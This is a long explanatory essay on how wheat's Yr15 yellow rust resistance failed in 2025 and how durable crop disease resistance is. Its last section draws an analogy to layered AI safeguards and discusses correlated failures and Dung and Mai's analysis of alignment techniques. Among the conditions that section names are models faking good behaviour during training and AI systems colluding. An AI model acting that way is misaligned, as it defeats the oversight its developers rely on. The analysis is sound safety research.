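In late March 2025, several wheat varieties in an AHDB trial grown without fungicide near Sunderland had yellow rust, although the Recommended List classed them as resistant when young. In early April, before any laboratory had confirmed the cause, AHDB told farmers not to rely on its published yellow rust ratings. Many farmers adjusted their spraying in time, and a dry spring helped.

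Trial staff sent infected leaves from sites near Sunderland and Berwick-upon-Tweed to the UK Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey, which Niab runs. The survey began in 1967 in response to an outbreak of yellow rust on Rothwell Perdix, a wheat variety that had been resistant until then.

In the survey's test, researchers multiply the spores on a wheat variety that every strain can infect, then apply them to 18 other wheat lines with known resistance genes. The lines that become diseased show which genes the strain can overcome. Davis and colleagues tested three early isolates this way, from the varieties KWS Dawsum, Champion and KWS Palladium, and all three could overcome *Yr15*. Sequencing two of them suggested that the strain had evolved from Warrior(-), a group of yellow rust already established in Britain, rather than arriving from abroad.

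The mutation probably happened in late 2024, according to AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* (2025). If so, the strain went from a single mutant to a national problem in about half a year. After the first sighting near Sunderland, AHDB saw the same pattern in trials in southern Scotland and then down the east coast of England as far as East Anglia.

Over the whole season, the survey received 257 samples from 28 counties. Niab's *Wheat rusts* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 24 isolates tested in detail could overcome *Yr15*. The survey gives priority to samples from varieties with high resistance ratings, as the USDA National Agricultural Library's *United Kingdom Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey* explains. In 2025, those were the varieties on which a new strain was most likely to turn up. The figure is therefore good evidence that *Yr15* had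 failed in many places, but a poor estimate of how common the strain was in British yellow rust as a whole.

### The same rating, different protection

AHDB rates each variety's resistance from 1 to 9, where 9 is the most resistant. Twelve of the 38 winter wheats on the list lost between two and five points. The table uses the new ratings and the losses from Farmers Weekly's *Popular wheat varieties see dramatic falls in yellow rust ratings* (2025).

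| Rating before | Rating after | Varieties |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | Mayflower, Beowulf |
| 9 | 5 | Blackstone, Dawsum, Typhoon |
| 9 | 6 | Newbie, Palladium |
| 9 | 7 | Astronomer |
| 8 | 4 | Champion |
| 8 | 6 | Cheer, Solitaire |
| 7 | 4 | Scope |

Eight of the varieties were rated 9, so a farmer had no reason to think one was safer than another. After *Yr15* failed, their ratings ranged from 4 to 7. The differences presumably come from other resistance genes, whose effects nobody could see while *Yr15* worked. AHDB believes that some other varieties also carry *Yr15*, but that their ratings hardly changed because they have further genes that still work against the new strain.

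The falls may understate the damage, because the new ratings average 33 trials and the strain had not reached all of them. AHDB normally combines three years of data but used only 2025 this time, because earlier results came from a rust population that no longer existed. It had done this only once before, in 2016, after another large shift in the fungus.

AHDB bases its ratings on the amount of disease in the field. Breeders do not always disclose which genes a variety carries, and even its parentage may be unknown. The ratings were therefore accurate for the 2024 crop, but no one could tell from them how much of it depended on one gene. Scores for how often AI systems refuse harmful requests have the same limitation, because systems with equal scores may or may not depend on the same safeguard.

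### Across Europe

The resistance gene *Yr15* had protected nearly half the wheat area of northern and western Europe, according to Aarhus University's *New knowledge provides farmers with better tools for variety selection*. By early June 2025, a new strain of yellow rust was spreading on resistant wheat in Denmark. Researchers could follow it closely because they had sown Mariboss, a variety with *Yr15*, at more than 80 trial sites across Europe the previous autumn. Rust on Mariboss was an early sign that the strain had arrived.

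Aarhus University's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026* (2026) reported in March 2026 that laboratory tests had confirmed the strain in eight countries. Observers also found signs of it in Norway, Poland, Hungary and Austria during the 2026 season, which brought the total to 13 countries, according to the university's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* (2026).

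The Danish centre also tested seedlings of more than 120 leading European wheats against eight strains of yellow rust. The new strain, called the Champion race, caused more disease on a wider range of varieties than its ability to overcome *Yr15* would explain. It may also overcome other, unidentified resistance genes, or it may be a fitter fungus. The second possibility would be hard to reconcile with models in which virulence makes a pathogen worse at infecting other plants, because this strain would have become virulent with no visible loss of fitness.

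### The response up to December 2026

AHDB published its new ratings in August 2025, months earlier than usual, so that farmers could use them when planning for the next harvest, but in early 2026 about half of the wheat in the ground was still vulnerable. Many of the varieties due to replace it were vulnerable too, since about 40 per cent of the candidates for future lists also carried *Yr15*. A new wheat takes roughly ten years to develop, so breeders had chosen the parents of those candidates long before the gene failed.

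Farmers also had reasons to keep growing susceptible wheat. AHDB's *The new Recommended Lists (RL) is packed full of options* (2025) includes a new variety, KWS Aintree, which has a yellow rust rating of only 3 but yields 4 per cent more than Champion. With enough fungicide, it can be the more profitable choice.

Researchers are looking for replacement genes in old wheats. The John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat* describes a project that uses the Watkins collection of traditional wheats, assembled in the 1920s and 1930s. The UK government and its research funding agency are paying for the work. Researchers had already found 33 lines in the collection that resist the Warrior group of strains, and 32 of them also resist the new strain.

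Jones (2026) reported in *Cereals 2026* that more seed of feed wheats with good yellow rust resistance was due to go on sale for autumn 2026. AHDB's list for 2027/28, published on 30 November 2026, adds several more resistant varieties. The most striking is KWS Checkmate, which has a yellow rust rating of 9. In AHDB's trials it yielded as much without fungicide as the comparison varieties did with it, according to FarmingUK's *New wheat hits 100% untreated yield benchmark in AHDB crop lists* (2026).

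KWS Dawsum also had a rating of 9, so the rating alone does not show whether KWS Checkmate's resistance will last any longer. Clare Lewis of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute in Norwich, has called for breeders to disclose more about their varieties and for geneticists to join the committees that recommend them. Nick Bird of the breeding company KWS says that major genes are far easier to use in a breeding programme but can hide the effects of other genes.

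### Had the cycle ended?

Four years before *Yr15* failed, Brown judged that the era of boom and bust was "for the most part long gone" in northwest Europe. Brown based this mainly on quantitative resistance, which breeders had built up over generations by discarding the most susceptible plants. On the 2021/22 list, more than 70 per cent of the winter wheat and winter barley varieties were rated at least 5 for all the main fungal leaf diseases.

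*Yr15* is a serious counterexample for yellow rust. While the gene worked, a wheat that relied on it looked as secure as one with many minor genes, so high ratings in 2021 could not show that the boom-and-bust cycle was over. Some of the highly rated varieties may have been in the middle of a long boom. Yellow rust was already the least convincing case. Brown describes a surge of new strains from 2011 onwards that surprised breeders, and another shift forced the 2016 revision of the ratings.

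Brown's more detailed claims hold up better. In the same chapter, Brown warns that genes for recognising a pathogen rarely stay effective for long, and that researchers had almost stopped mapping resistance genes in the region's cereals, so it was hard to know how many varieties shared the same gene. In 2025, Niab was still using DNA tests to find out which popular wheats carried *Yr15* after the rust had begun to spread on them.

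The bust was also milder than it could have been. None of the twelve varieties fell below a rating of 4, and about half of the varieties on the list kept their rating or lost a single point. Breeders seem to have become better at limiting the damage when a major gene fails than at preventing the failure. Brown's judgement may still be right for other cereal diseases, since one yellow rust gene is very little evidence about them.

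### Single genes that lasted

The gene *mlo* has protected spring barley against powdery mildew since 1979. This case is particularly useful because the fungus readily overcomes resistance genes. McDonald and Linde score it among the pathogens most likely to evolve quickly, and it overcame a series of other major genes in European spring barley. *mlo* also gives nearly complete control, so strong effects alone cannot explain why those genes failed.

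*mlo* resistance has most likely lasted because of how it works. *mlo* is a non-working version of a barley gene that normally holds back the plant's defences against mildew, so without the working gene those defences are stronger. A typical R gene detects a molecule from the pathogen, which can escape detection by losing that molecule. *mlo* resistance does not depend on detecting a molecule, so the fungus has to overcome the stronger defences themselves.

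A pathogen can usually lose a molecule more easily than it can gain a new ability, because damage at many points can stop a gene from working. For example, if one spore in 100,000 had lost the molecule that a receptor detects, and one in 100 million had a particular change that gave it a new ability, a population of 100 million spores would contain about 1,000 with the loss and one with the new ability.

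Some fungi that feed on dead tissue make toxins that work only on plants with a matching receptor, so the receptor makes a plant susceptible rather than resistant. Brown suggests that resistance from lacking the receptor may last, because a mutation that stops a toxin from binding makes the fungus less harmful. Such mutations arise easily, but to overcome the resistance the fungus would need a toxin that acts on something else in the plant.

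However, a gene that does not depend on recognition can still fail easily. For example, a single amino acid change in potato virus Y was enough to defeat the pepper gene *pvr2³*. How long a resistance gene lasts depends on how difficult the necessary change is for the pathogen, and whether the defence relies on recognition is only a rough guide to that difficulty. *Yr15* lasted longer than many people would have predicted for a single major gene.

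Slow spread has also kept some virus-resistance genes useful. Barley yellow mosaic virus, which lives in the soil, has overcome single resistance genes in barley, but it spreads so slowly that breeders have had time to introduce new ones, according to Brown. Farmers can keep relying on the old gene until the new strain reaches their fields. Growers of *Yr15* wheat did not have this extra time, because wind carries rust spores over large areas.

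### How much depends on the pathogen

McDonald and Linde's comparison of 34 plant diseases also gives a rough measure of how much the pathogen matters. The table compares the correlations for mutation and reproduction with those for the other traits they scored. A correlation of 1 would mean that a trait put the pathogens in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that it did not help to order them. The P value is the chance of a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, if the trait made no difference.

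| Trait | Correlation with speed of failure | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| Movement between places | 0.26 | 0.141 |
| Population size | 0.26 | 0.141 |
| Way of reproducing | −0.32 | 0.063 |
| Mutation rate and movement together | 0.35 | 0.044 |
| The same, without one nematode | 0.46 | 0.007 |

These relationships are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. If the tests of the four traits were independent, there would also be a nearly one in five chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck.

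The last row needs particular caution. The nematode scored low because it hardly moves on its own, yet it overcame resistance quickly. McDonald and Linde suggest that farm machinery, soil and water carry it further than they had assumed. This is plausible, but they removed the nematode after seeing that it did not fit. They call the analysis preliminary and say that accurate records of how long resistance lasted are usually unavailable.

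Individual cases support a modest version of their idea. The fungi that cause wilts in tomato, melon and banana, which live in the soil and do not reproduce sexually, scored low on expected evolution and got the lowest score for how quickly they had actually overcome resistance. Flax rust and rice blast, which spread through the air, scored high on both.

The pathogen cannot fully explain how long a gene's resistance lasts, because genes against the same pathogen can last for very different lengths of time. In rice, *Xa-3* had held against bacterial blight for at least 15 years when McDonald and Linde wrote. Strains that could overcome another gene, *Xa-4*, became common within three or four years of its release in the 1970s. Farmers continued to plant varieties with *Xa-4* widely. The gene still had a small effect, and together with several minor genes it controlled the disease.

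### Why farm records cannot settle the cause

A gene with a strong effect gives a variety a high rating, which encourages farmers to plant it. The large area then favours any strain that can overcome the gene. Strength, area and selection pressure therefore tend to rise together, and a record of which genes failed cannot separate their effects. For example, nobody knows how long *Yr15* would have lasted in Britain if it had covered only a tenth of the wheat area.

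The choice of genes adds another bias. Brown cites a 2019 review by Cowger and Brown, which suggests that breeders preferred the recognition genes with the strongest effects and that academics then studied the same ones because they were the easiest to work with. The review also found that pathogens overcome recognition genes with small or moderate effects slowly enough for breeders to keep up. The poor reputation of single genes may therefore come partly from the attention given to those with the strongest effects. The opposite bias affects *mlo*, which interested researchers partly because it had lasted. According to Brown, only a small minority of major genes act on the plant's defences as *mlo* does, so the case for their durability rests on few examples.

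The measured lifetime of a resistance gene depends on when the count begins. *Yr15* lasted more than 35 years from its transfer to bread wheat, but somewhat less than 30 from the start of its wide use. By 2024 it could reasonably be called durable under Johnson's definition, which requires long and widespread cultivation where the disease thrives, but it failed in spring 2025.

Many other genes never get a full test, because the varieties carrying them disappear for reasons unrelated to disease. Several malting barleys dropped off the 2027/28 list after demand for malt fell. If farmers stop growing a variety while its resistance still works, the record shows only that the resistance lasted at least that long.

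## Farm records of many-gene resistance

British wheat growers heard within weeks that *Yr15* had failed, but nobody issues a warning when a variety's many-gene resistance loses a tenth of its strength, so the evidence comes mostly from long series of variety trials. Cowger and Brown (2019), in *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops*, reviewed the record and concluded that quantitative resistance has usually been much more durable than major-gene resistance. Some of it has eroded, especially where farmers grew it widely and epidemics were regular, but generally more slowly than major-gene resistance. Johnson's definition requires durability to be judged under those conditions, so the cases of erosion are stronger evidence than resistance that lasted a long time on a few farms would be.

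Cowger and Brown also argue that publication bias makes quantitative resistance look less durable than it is, since a researcher who finds the same level of disease ten years in a row may never publish the result. Counting published cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often resistance erodes. Official variety trials avoid much of this problem because they record every variety tested, whether or not its resistance changes.

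### Resistance that lasted

Septoria tritici blotch, usually called Septoria, is the most economically important wheat disease in northwest Europe. Breeders there have relied almost completely on quantitative resistance to it. In 1985, all the fully recommended winter wheats in Britain had a Septoria rating of 3 or 4 on a scale where 9 is the most resistant. On the 2021/22 list, 13 of the 33 varieties were rated 7 or 8, and only two were as low as 4. Brown considers this resistance durable. The fungus that causes Septoria overcame the major gene *Stb16q* within a few years, so it can evidently adapt quickly.

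Powdery mildew allows a similar comparison between barley and wheat, since closely related forms of one fungus attack both crops. Slides from BCPC (2016), a British crop protection organisation, contrast barley, where major genes went through repeated booms and busts, with wheat, where breeders consistently selected partial resistance. Mildew was one of the most serious leaf diseases of wheat until the early 1980s, and is now hard to find in the drier parts of the UK. The comparison is imperfect because wheat breeders also used some major genes, though these contributed little to long-term control.

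A harder test came in 2011, when a genetically diverse population of yellow rust from eastern Asia spread through western Europe. It quickly overcame major genes in the wheats Warrior and Torch. Many varieties with quantitative resistance remained well protected, and two of them, Crusoe and Revelation, stayed highly resistant through further changes in the fungus in 2014 and 2016. Breeders had selected most of this resistance against the old European strains. To explain this, Brown suggests that quantitative resistance may act mainly on later steps in the plant's defences, which work whatever molecules the fungus carries. JB Diego became more resistant when the new population arrived, though, so at least some of its quantitative resistance depended on the strain.

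*Role of Effector-Sensitivity Gene Interactions and Durability of Quantitative Resistance* (Cowger, Ward and colleagues, 2020) looked for erosion in wheat's resistance to a related disease, Septoria nodorum blotch. The study used trials in North Carolina from 2009 to 2018, in which researchers spread infected local straw over the plots every year. Most of the 2,161 wheat lines stayed in the trials for less than three years, but 19 varieties stayed for at least seven, and one more had five years of results. The researchers tested whether the disease had worsened faster on some of these 20 varieties than on others. They found no evidence of this on the glumes, the husks around the grain, and only weak evidence on the leaves.

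However, the average amount of disease across all 20 varieties rose significantly. Cowger and colleagues attribute the rise to better trial methods, such as irrigation, which helps the fungus infect the plants. This is plausible, but a fungus slowly adapting to all the varieties at the same rate would have produced the same result. The comparison is good evidence that no variety's resistance eroded much faster than the others', but weaker evidence that none eroded.

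A genetic search supports the view that many genes were involved. Cowger and colleagues tested 1,231 lines with about 55,000 DNA markers and found no single region with a detectable effect on leaf resistance. The same search found a region with a large effect on glume resistance, so the method could detect a strong gene.

### Resistance that eroded

The French wheat Renan, created in 1989, resisted Septoria well until the end of the 1990s. Some strains of the fungus then overcame that resistance, although Renan's overall resistance remains reasonably good, according to *Resistance of the Wheat Cultivar 'Renan' to Septoria Leaf Blotch* (Langlands-Perry, Cuenin and colleagues, 2021). To find out what the resistance consisted of, the researchers crossed Renan with a susceptible wheat and infected the offspring with two strains, only one of which could infect Renan. They found three QTL. One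 worked against both strains, and the other two each worked against only one.

That mixture could explain Renan's history. If a strain escapes the specific QTL but not the general one, the variety loses only part of its protection. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not follow the fungus through the 1990s.

Resistance has declined more widely against two fungal leaf diseases of barley, net blotch and Rhynchosporium. British resistance ratings for both have tended to fall over the years in most varieties but not all. Brown thinks the fungi have adapted to resistance genes that work only against certain strains. Yet most winter barleys on the 2021/22 list had a rating of 6 or 7 for net blotch, and four older varieties, Amarena, Boot, Camion and Colibri, had stayed above 7 throughout their time in cultivation.

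Resistance can also erode quickly. *Adaptation of a plant pathogen to partial host resistance* reports that downy mildew rapidly adapted to partially resistant grapevines, but still produced 74 per cent fewer spores on them than on the susceptible variety Cabernet Sauvignon. That remaining protection would give growers good reason to keep planting the resistant vines, whereas a major gene that has failed may leave little or none.

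### Twenty years of ageing in German wheat

The cases above come from researchers who already suspected that resistance had lasted or weakened. Laidig, Feike and colleagues (2021), in *Breeding progress of disease resistance and impact of disease severity*, instead measured how resistance changed with age across official German wheat trials from 1983 to 2019. Their work is also a useful check on the review, the British chapter and the North Carolina study, which all had Brown as an author.

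The German trials grow each variety both with and without fungicide. If resistance weakens as the variety ages, disease should increase in the untreated plots relative to the treated ones. Laidig and colleagues estimated this change for 56 varieties with more than three years of results. The table gives the increase in disease between a variety's first and twentieth year in the trials, on a scale from 1 to 9 where, unlike in Britain, 9 is the worst. A rise from 3 to 5 would mean that the diseased share of the leaf area grew from 2–5 per cent to 8–14 per cent. The descriptions of resistance to yellow rust and Septoria tritici blotch follow Brown's account of the wider region.

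| Disease | Main kind of resistance | Increase in disease score |
|---|---|---|
| Brown rust | Major genes | 1.6 |
| Powdery mildew | Major genes | 1.0 |
| Yellow rust | Major genes and quantitative | 0.8 |
| Septoria tritici blotch | Quantitative | 0.6 |
| Septoria nodorum blotch | Quantitative | 0.2 |
| Tan spot | Probably quantitative | 0.1, not significant |

The order fits the usual view of the two kinds of resistance, but the diseases also differed in other ways, which makes the evidence less conclusive. Septoria nodorum blotch became much rarer in Germany after 2006, and in the last four years of the study it appeared at only one or two sites a year. Resistance to such a rare disease is under little pressure. The decline also cannot be credited entirely to breeders, because falling sulphur dioxide pollution seems to have made conditions worse for the fungus.

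The oldest varieties in such a study are the survivors. Brown rust increased with a variety's age up to about 15 years and then seemed to decline. Laidig and colleagues explain that the only five older varieties had relatively stable resistance. Varieties that failed badly had probably left the trials long before.

Farmers' fields can stay equally well protected as individual varieties weaken, because breeders keep replacing those varieties. Laidig and colleagues compare their results with a study by Ahlemeyer and Friedt, who grew 90 varieties registered between 1966 and 2007 side by side in 2012–2014. Over a comparable 35 years, mildew resistance appeared to improve by 2.7 points in the side-by-side trials but by only 1.3 in the long-term records. The old varieties had presumably done better against the mildew of their own time than against modern strains. If so, about half of the breeders'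 progress went into keeping up with the fungus.

### Telling slow erosion from a bad year

Weather can hide slow erosion in trial records as well as on farms. Suppose a variety's true rating falls by 0.05 points a year, or half a point in a decade, while weather and trial conditions shift the measured rating by about 0.5 points from year to year. If these shifts are independent, a straight line through n years of results estimates the yearly change with a standard error of

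0.5 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With seven years of data, the standard error is 0.09, nearly twice the decline. It falls to 0.055 with ten years and 0.019 with 20 years, when the decline would probably be detectable. The reference varieties stayed in the German trials for about seven years on average. Laidig and colleagues could detect slow changes only by combining many varieties, and the combined result gives little information about any one of them.

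This may reconcile two accounts of Septoria. At the German rate of 0.6 points in 20 years, resistance would fall by 0.3 points in ten, which British growers would hardly notice over the commercial life of a variety. For a farmer choosing next year's seed, it is then reasonable to call the resistance durable, even if the fungus is adapting.

British ratings can also mislead, because AHDB fixes points on the scale with control varieties. In 2010, the mildew ratings of spring oats dropped by about a point, although the oats had not become less resistant. The ratings dropped because the variety that marked the susceptible end of the scale had been less diseased than expected in several trials. Conversely, if the controls and the other varieties all became less resistant together, the ratings might barely change.

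Breeders often do not know which genes a variety carries, so they may infer the kind of resistance from its history, which also risks circular reasoning. The winter barley Valerie's brown rust resistance rating fell from 8.5 to 6 between the 2020/21 and 2021/22 lists, while the ratings of most other winter barleys were stable. A hidden major gene would explain the fall, but if every sudden loss counts as evidence of a major gene, quantitative resistance can never be found to fail suddenly. Genetic searches like the one in North Carolina help avoid this problem because they examine the genes without relying on how long the resistance lasted.

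### Selecting resistance without knowing the genes

British breeders made winter wheat highly resistant to mildew without anyone identifying any of the quantitative genes responsible. Over many generations, they grew very large numbers of plants and discarded those with too much disease.

A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose two parents differ in ten minor genes, and one parent has eight of the helpful versions and the other has two. If the genes pass on independently, each fully inbred offspring has an even chance of receiving either parent's version of each gene. The average offspring has five helpful versions, fewer than the better parent, but about one in 1,000 has all ten. Among 100,000 offspring, about 100 would therefore have all ten and be more resistant than either parent. A breeder could not identify exactly those 100 from one season's disease scores, but could gradually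 raise the average resistance by discarding the most diseased plants in each generation.

A typical wheat-breeding company starts with several hundred thousand to more than a million second-generation plants a year and ends with a few lines, often fewer than ten, that are good enough for official trials. Breeders rarely select for disease resistance as hard as they could, because the plants they threw out might include rare combinations of genes for high yield. They make small improvements in many traits and then use the best varieties as parents for the next round.

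Brown argues that breeders can select for quantitative resistance without measuring it exactly. They have to recognise plants that are too susceptible to keep, which is much easier than measuring exactly how resistant each plant is. In the 1970s and 1980s, wheat breeders made great progress against mildew by rating plants as either acceptable or too susceptible. Researchers often describe quantitative resistance as difficult to select, and Brown, who names Pilet-Nayel and colleagues' review as an example, says this confuses selection with measurement.

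The reply fits the small barley plots in which drifting spores blurred the differences between varieties. Drift would ruin a measurement of the best variety, but the worst would probably still look bad enough to discard. Brown limits the claim to "many diseases of cereals", and some diseases are clearly harder to breed against. Field trials for eyespot, which attacks the base of the stem, take longer, and progress has been slower. For Ramularia leaf spot of barley, the ranking of varieties changed so much between sites, even neighbouring ones, that progress stalled once breeders had removed the most susceptible lines.

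The official system also excludes weak varieties. A new cereal needs a rating of at least 3 for most of the main fungal diseases, and at least 4 for Septoria, to enter AHDB's Recommended List. In effect, these minimums are the lowest levels of resistance at which a good spray programme can still control the disease. KWS Aintree, the high-yielding wheat with a yellow rust rating of 3, would only just meet the standard Brown describes.

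The standards exist partly to protect neighbouring fields, since a very susceptible variety produces spores that can overwhelm moderate resistance there. Brown argues that moderate resistance in most varieties is an effective way to control a disease nationally. Such widespread resistance also makes breeding easier. Once nearly all the parents are at least moderately resistant to mildew, most of their offspring are too, and breeders discard fewer plants.

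### What a strong gene hides

This method depends on seeing which plants are diseased. While a working major gene masks the background resistance, the breeder can select only for other traits, such as yield or quality. In the ten-gene example, only about one offspring in 18 would match the better parent by chance, so most of the chosen lines would have weaker background resistance than that parent.

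In 1963, Van der Plank described a potato variety called Vertifolia that carried strong R genes against late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine of the 1840s. When the blight overcame those genes, Vertifolia suffered more than varieties with fewer R genes, because its background resistance was poor. Plant pathologists call such a loss of background resistance the Vertifolia effect. *Durable resistance to late blight (Phytophthora infestans) in old potato cultivars* explains that potato breeders liked R genes because they were easy to work with, but the genes failed so quickly that specialists stopped recommending them.

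One variety is weak evidence for a general effect. Vertifolia's ancestors might have had poor background resistance before breeders added the R genes, and a loss of background resistance is hard to document because researchers rarely know how resistant the earlier generations were. Spring barley provides a longer record. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, European breeders introduced a new major gene against mildew about every three years, and the fungus overcame all of them, in some cases within two years of the first variety's release. Combining the genes worked no better. Some of the failures were severe because the varieties had little background resistance.

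Later events make masking a more convincing explanation. In the 1980s, breeders began to select for partial resistance and also introduced *mlo*. Most current spring barleys without *mlo* have very high quantitative resistance to mildew. Brown suggests that using fewer major genes may have helped, because breeders could again see which plants had better background resistance. But breeders also became more interested in partial resistance at that time, so we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from the end of masking.

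Crops can lose partial resistance when a disease is rare or absent, just as they can when a major gene controls it. The BCPC slides give the example of Lal Bahadur, a wheat from India, where mildew is rare and breeders have not selected against it. They compare it with Paragon, a wheat from Britain, where mildew is common. A similar loss happened in Britain in the mid-1950s, when hardly anyone knew of Septoria as a wheat disease. Breeders used a German variety for its yield and its resistance to yellow rust, and unknowingly brought in genes that made wheat more susceptible to Septoria. These genes spread through British pedigrees.

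Success against wheat mildew now creates the same risk, because breeders have difficulty finding sites where the disease is reliably severe enough to separate resistant lines from susceptible ones. Similarly, a developer who tested each new AI model only behind a very effective filter might not notice if the model's own refusals weakened from one version to the next, because the filter could keep the test results unchanged.

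### When the background is good

The failure of a major gene does less harm if the variety also has strong quantitative resistance. Brown gives three examples: the spring barley NFC Tipple and the winter wheat Gladiator, both against brown rust, and the winter oat Mascani, against crown rust. Each variety had enough quantitative resistance for farmers to keep controlling the disease after the major gene failed. Mascani may not have had a major gene, but if it did, the gene failed between 2014 and 2016, and moderate quantitative resistance continued to protect the variety.

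A strong background also keeps a variety profitable for its breeder after the major gene stops boosting its rating. It may also make the gene last longer, as Darmor's background did for *Rlm6*. These three farm histories cannot show that, because nobody grew the same genes in weaker backgrounds for comparison.

The difficulty is knowing in advance which varieties have a good background. In 2021, the wheat LG Astronomer had a brown rust rating of 9, and Brown did not know whether this came from a major gene that might fail or from outstanding quantitative resistance. Genomic selection may help to answer such questions. Breeders measure disease on a set of training lines, read each line's DNA at thousands of points, and fit a statistical model that gives every point a small effect. For a new line, the prediction is

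predicted resistance = average + sum of the effects of the DNA versions it carries

Breeders can test for the major gene separately, by exposing the plants to varied strains or by reading the gene's DNA. The model then estimates how much resistance would remain if the gene failed. The training lines must lack the major gene or be exposed to strains that can overcome it, because otherwise the gene would hide the background resistance that the model is trained to predict. Brown presents genomic selection as a solution to masking, but gives no example of a prediction that was confirmed when a major gene later failed.

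### The costs of partial protection

Quantitative resistance leaves some disease, and the amount depends on the season. Laidig and colleagues estimated how much yield wheat lost as brown rust in the trials went from slight to very severe. Varieties with low susceptibility lost 2.5 per cent and highly susceptible ones lost 5.7 per cent. For yellow rust, the figures were 3.3 and 6.1 per cent. Good resistance roughly halved the loss, but farmers would still have lost some yield in a bad rust year. Brown thinks wheats will need to achieve Septoria ratings of 6 to 8 consistently before farmers can stop relying on routine fungicide.

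Some quantitative resistance is also weak in young plants. A farmer who sees rust on seedlings has to trust that the crop will resist it later, and one who has had a supposedly resistant variety fail may prefer to spray.

Resistance can conflict with yield and with protection against other diseases. Farmers Weekly's *Breeding will become crucial as the role of pesticides declines* reports Brown's example of dwarfing genes, which shorten wheat and tend to increase mildew but reduce damage from fusarium, a fungal disease of the ear. Short plants also tend to have more Septoria because their leaves are closer together, so rain splashes spores between them more easily. Genes on one wheat chromosome produce larger, longer-lived leaves and higher yields, but also make Septoria more severe.

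Brown thinks such drawbacks have not stopped breeders from raising yield and resistance together, and the German trials support this. Between 1983 and 2019, yields rose considerably even in plots without fungicide, while wheat became less susceptible to most of the diseases studied. The time needed to breed resistance may be the more serious drawback. For stem rust, a wheat disease largely absent from northwest Europe since the 1950s, Brown estimates that breeders could build up acceptable durable resistance with 20 to 30 years of regular trials in places where the disease is common, but they would have to start before European farmers needed it.

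## AI safeguards in use: layers, filters and removed knowledge

AI safeguards have much shorter records than crop varieties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first released models with dedicated filters against biological weapons in May 2025, just as *Yr15* was failing after three decades. AI developers tend to use several safeguards together, which engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this approach when they describe their safety work. The protection it gives depends largely on whether the safeguards fail independently.

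### The arithmetic of layers

Dung and Mai compare one good safeguard with ten mediocre ones. The good one fails 1 per cent of the time. The others each fail 10 per cent of the time, but any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in 10 billion. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10 per cent, and the ten together are worse than the single good one.

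Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If one event, such as theft of the model, has a 1 per cent chance of disabling all ten safeguards, the total risk is at least 1 per cent, which is 100 million times the risk under full independence. Similarly, a shared final step limits what many refusal detectors can achieve.

Safeguards can also fail together without a single event causing them to. Suppose that one attack in 20 is so skilful that each safeguard misses it 90 per cent of the time, and that each misses about 6 per cent of the other attacks. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so a developer who tested them one by one would notice nothing unusual. But all ten would fail against 1.7 per cent of attacks, and adding ten more like them would only reduce this to 0.6 per cent.

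For two safeguards that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p at 10 per cent, both fail 1 per cent of the time if ρ is 0, 1.9 per cent if it is 0.1, and 5.5 per cent if it is 0.5. Even a weak correlation therefore nearly doubles the risk. A developer can estimate ρ by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and counting those that get past both, though the estimate may not hold for new kinds of attack.

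### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai also examined seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to behave well, looking for conditions that could defeat several of them at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another AI system, which follows written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behaviour without the supervisor's mistakes.

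Debate and iterated amplification are meant to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then trains those systems on the combined result. Representation engineering changes a model's internal directions, as in the refusal experiments. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

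Dung and Mai then judged whether each of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
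| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

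Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to all five, much like a breeder who stacked *Rlm1* and *LepR3*. These three techniques also fit most easily into how companies now train models, and human feedback is already standard. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore consider them a promising pair, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

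Some of the techniques may be hard to combine. Developers apply the feedback methods and representation engineering to a model that already has most of its abilities, whereas debate and amplification are meant for a model that learns its abilities and good behaviour together. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change, much as breeders like to have unused resistance genes.

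The table contains 49 judgements by two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. It shows whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely the condition or the failure is, so the results cannot be used in the arithmetic above. Unwillingness to pay differs from the other conditions because it stops developers from using a technique rather than making the technique fail in use.

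A few entries in Dung and Mai's table are debatable given their own text. They write that AI systems working on the parts of an amplified task might deceive or collude, but the table marks amplification as safe from both. They also describe very high AI abilities as a problem for Scientist AI, but the table lists this as unclear. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding about the three feedback methods.

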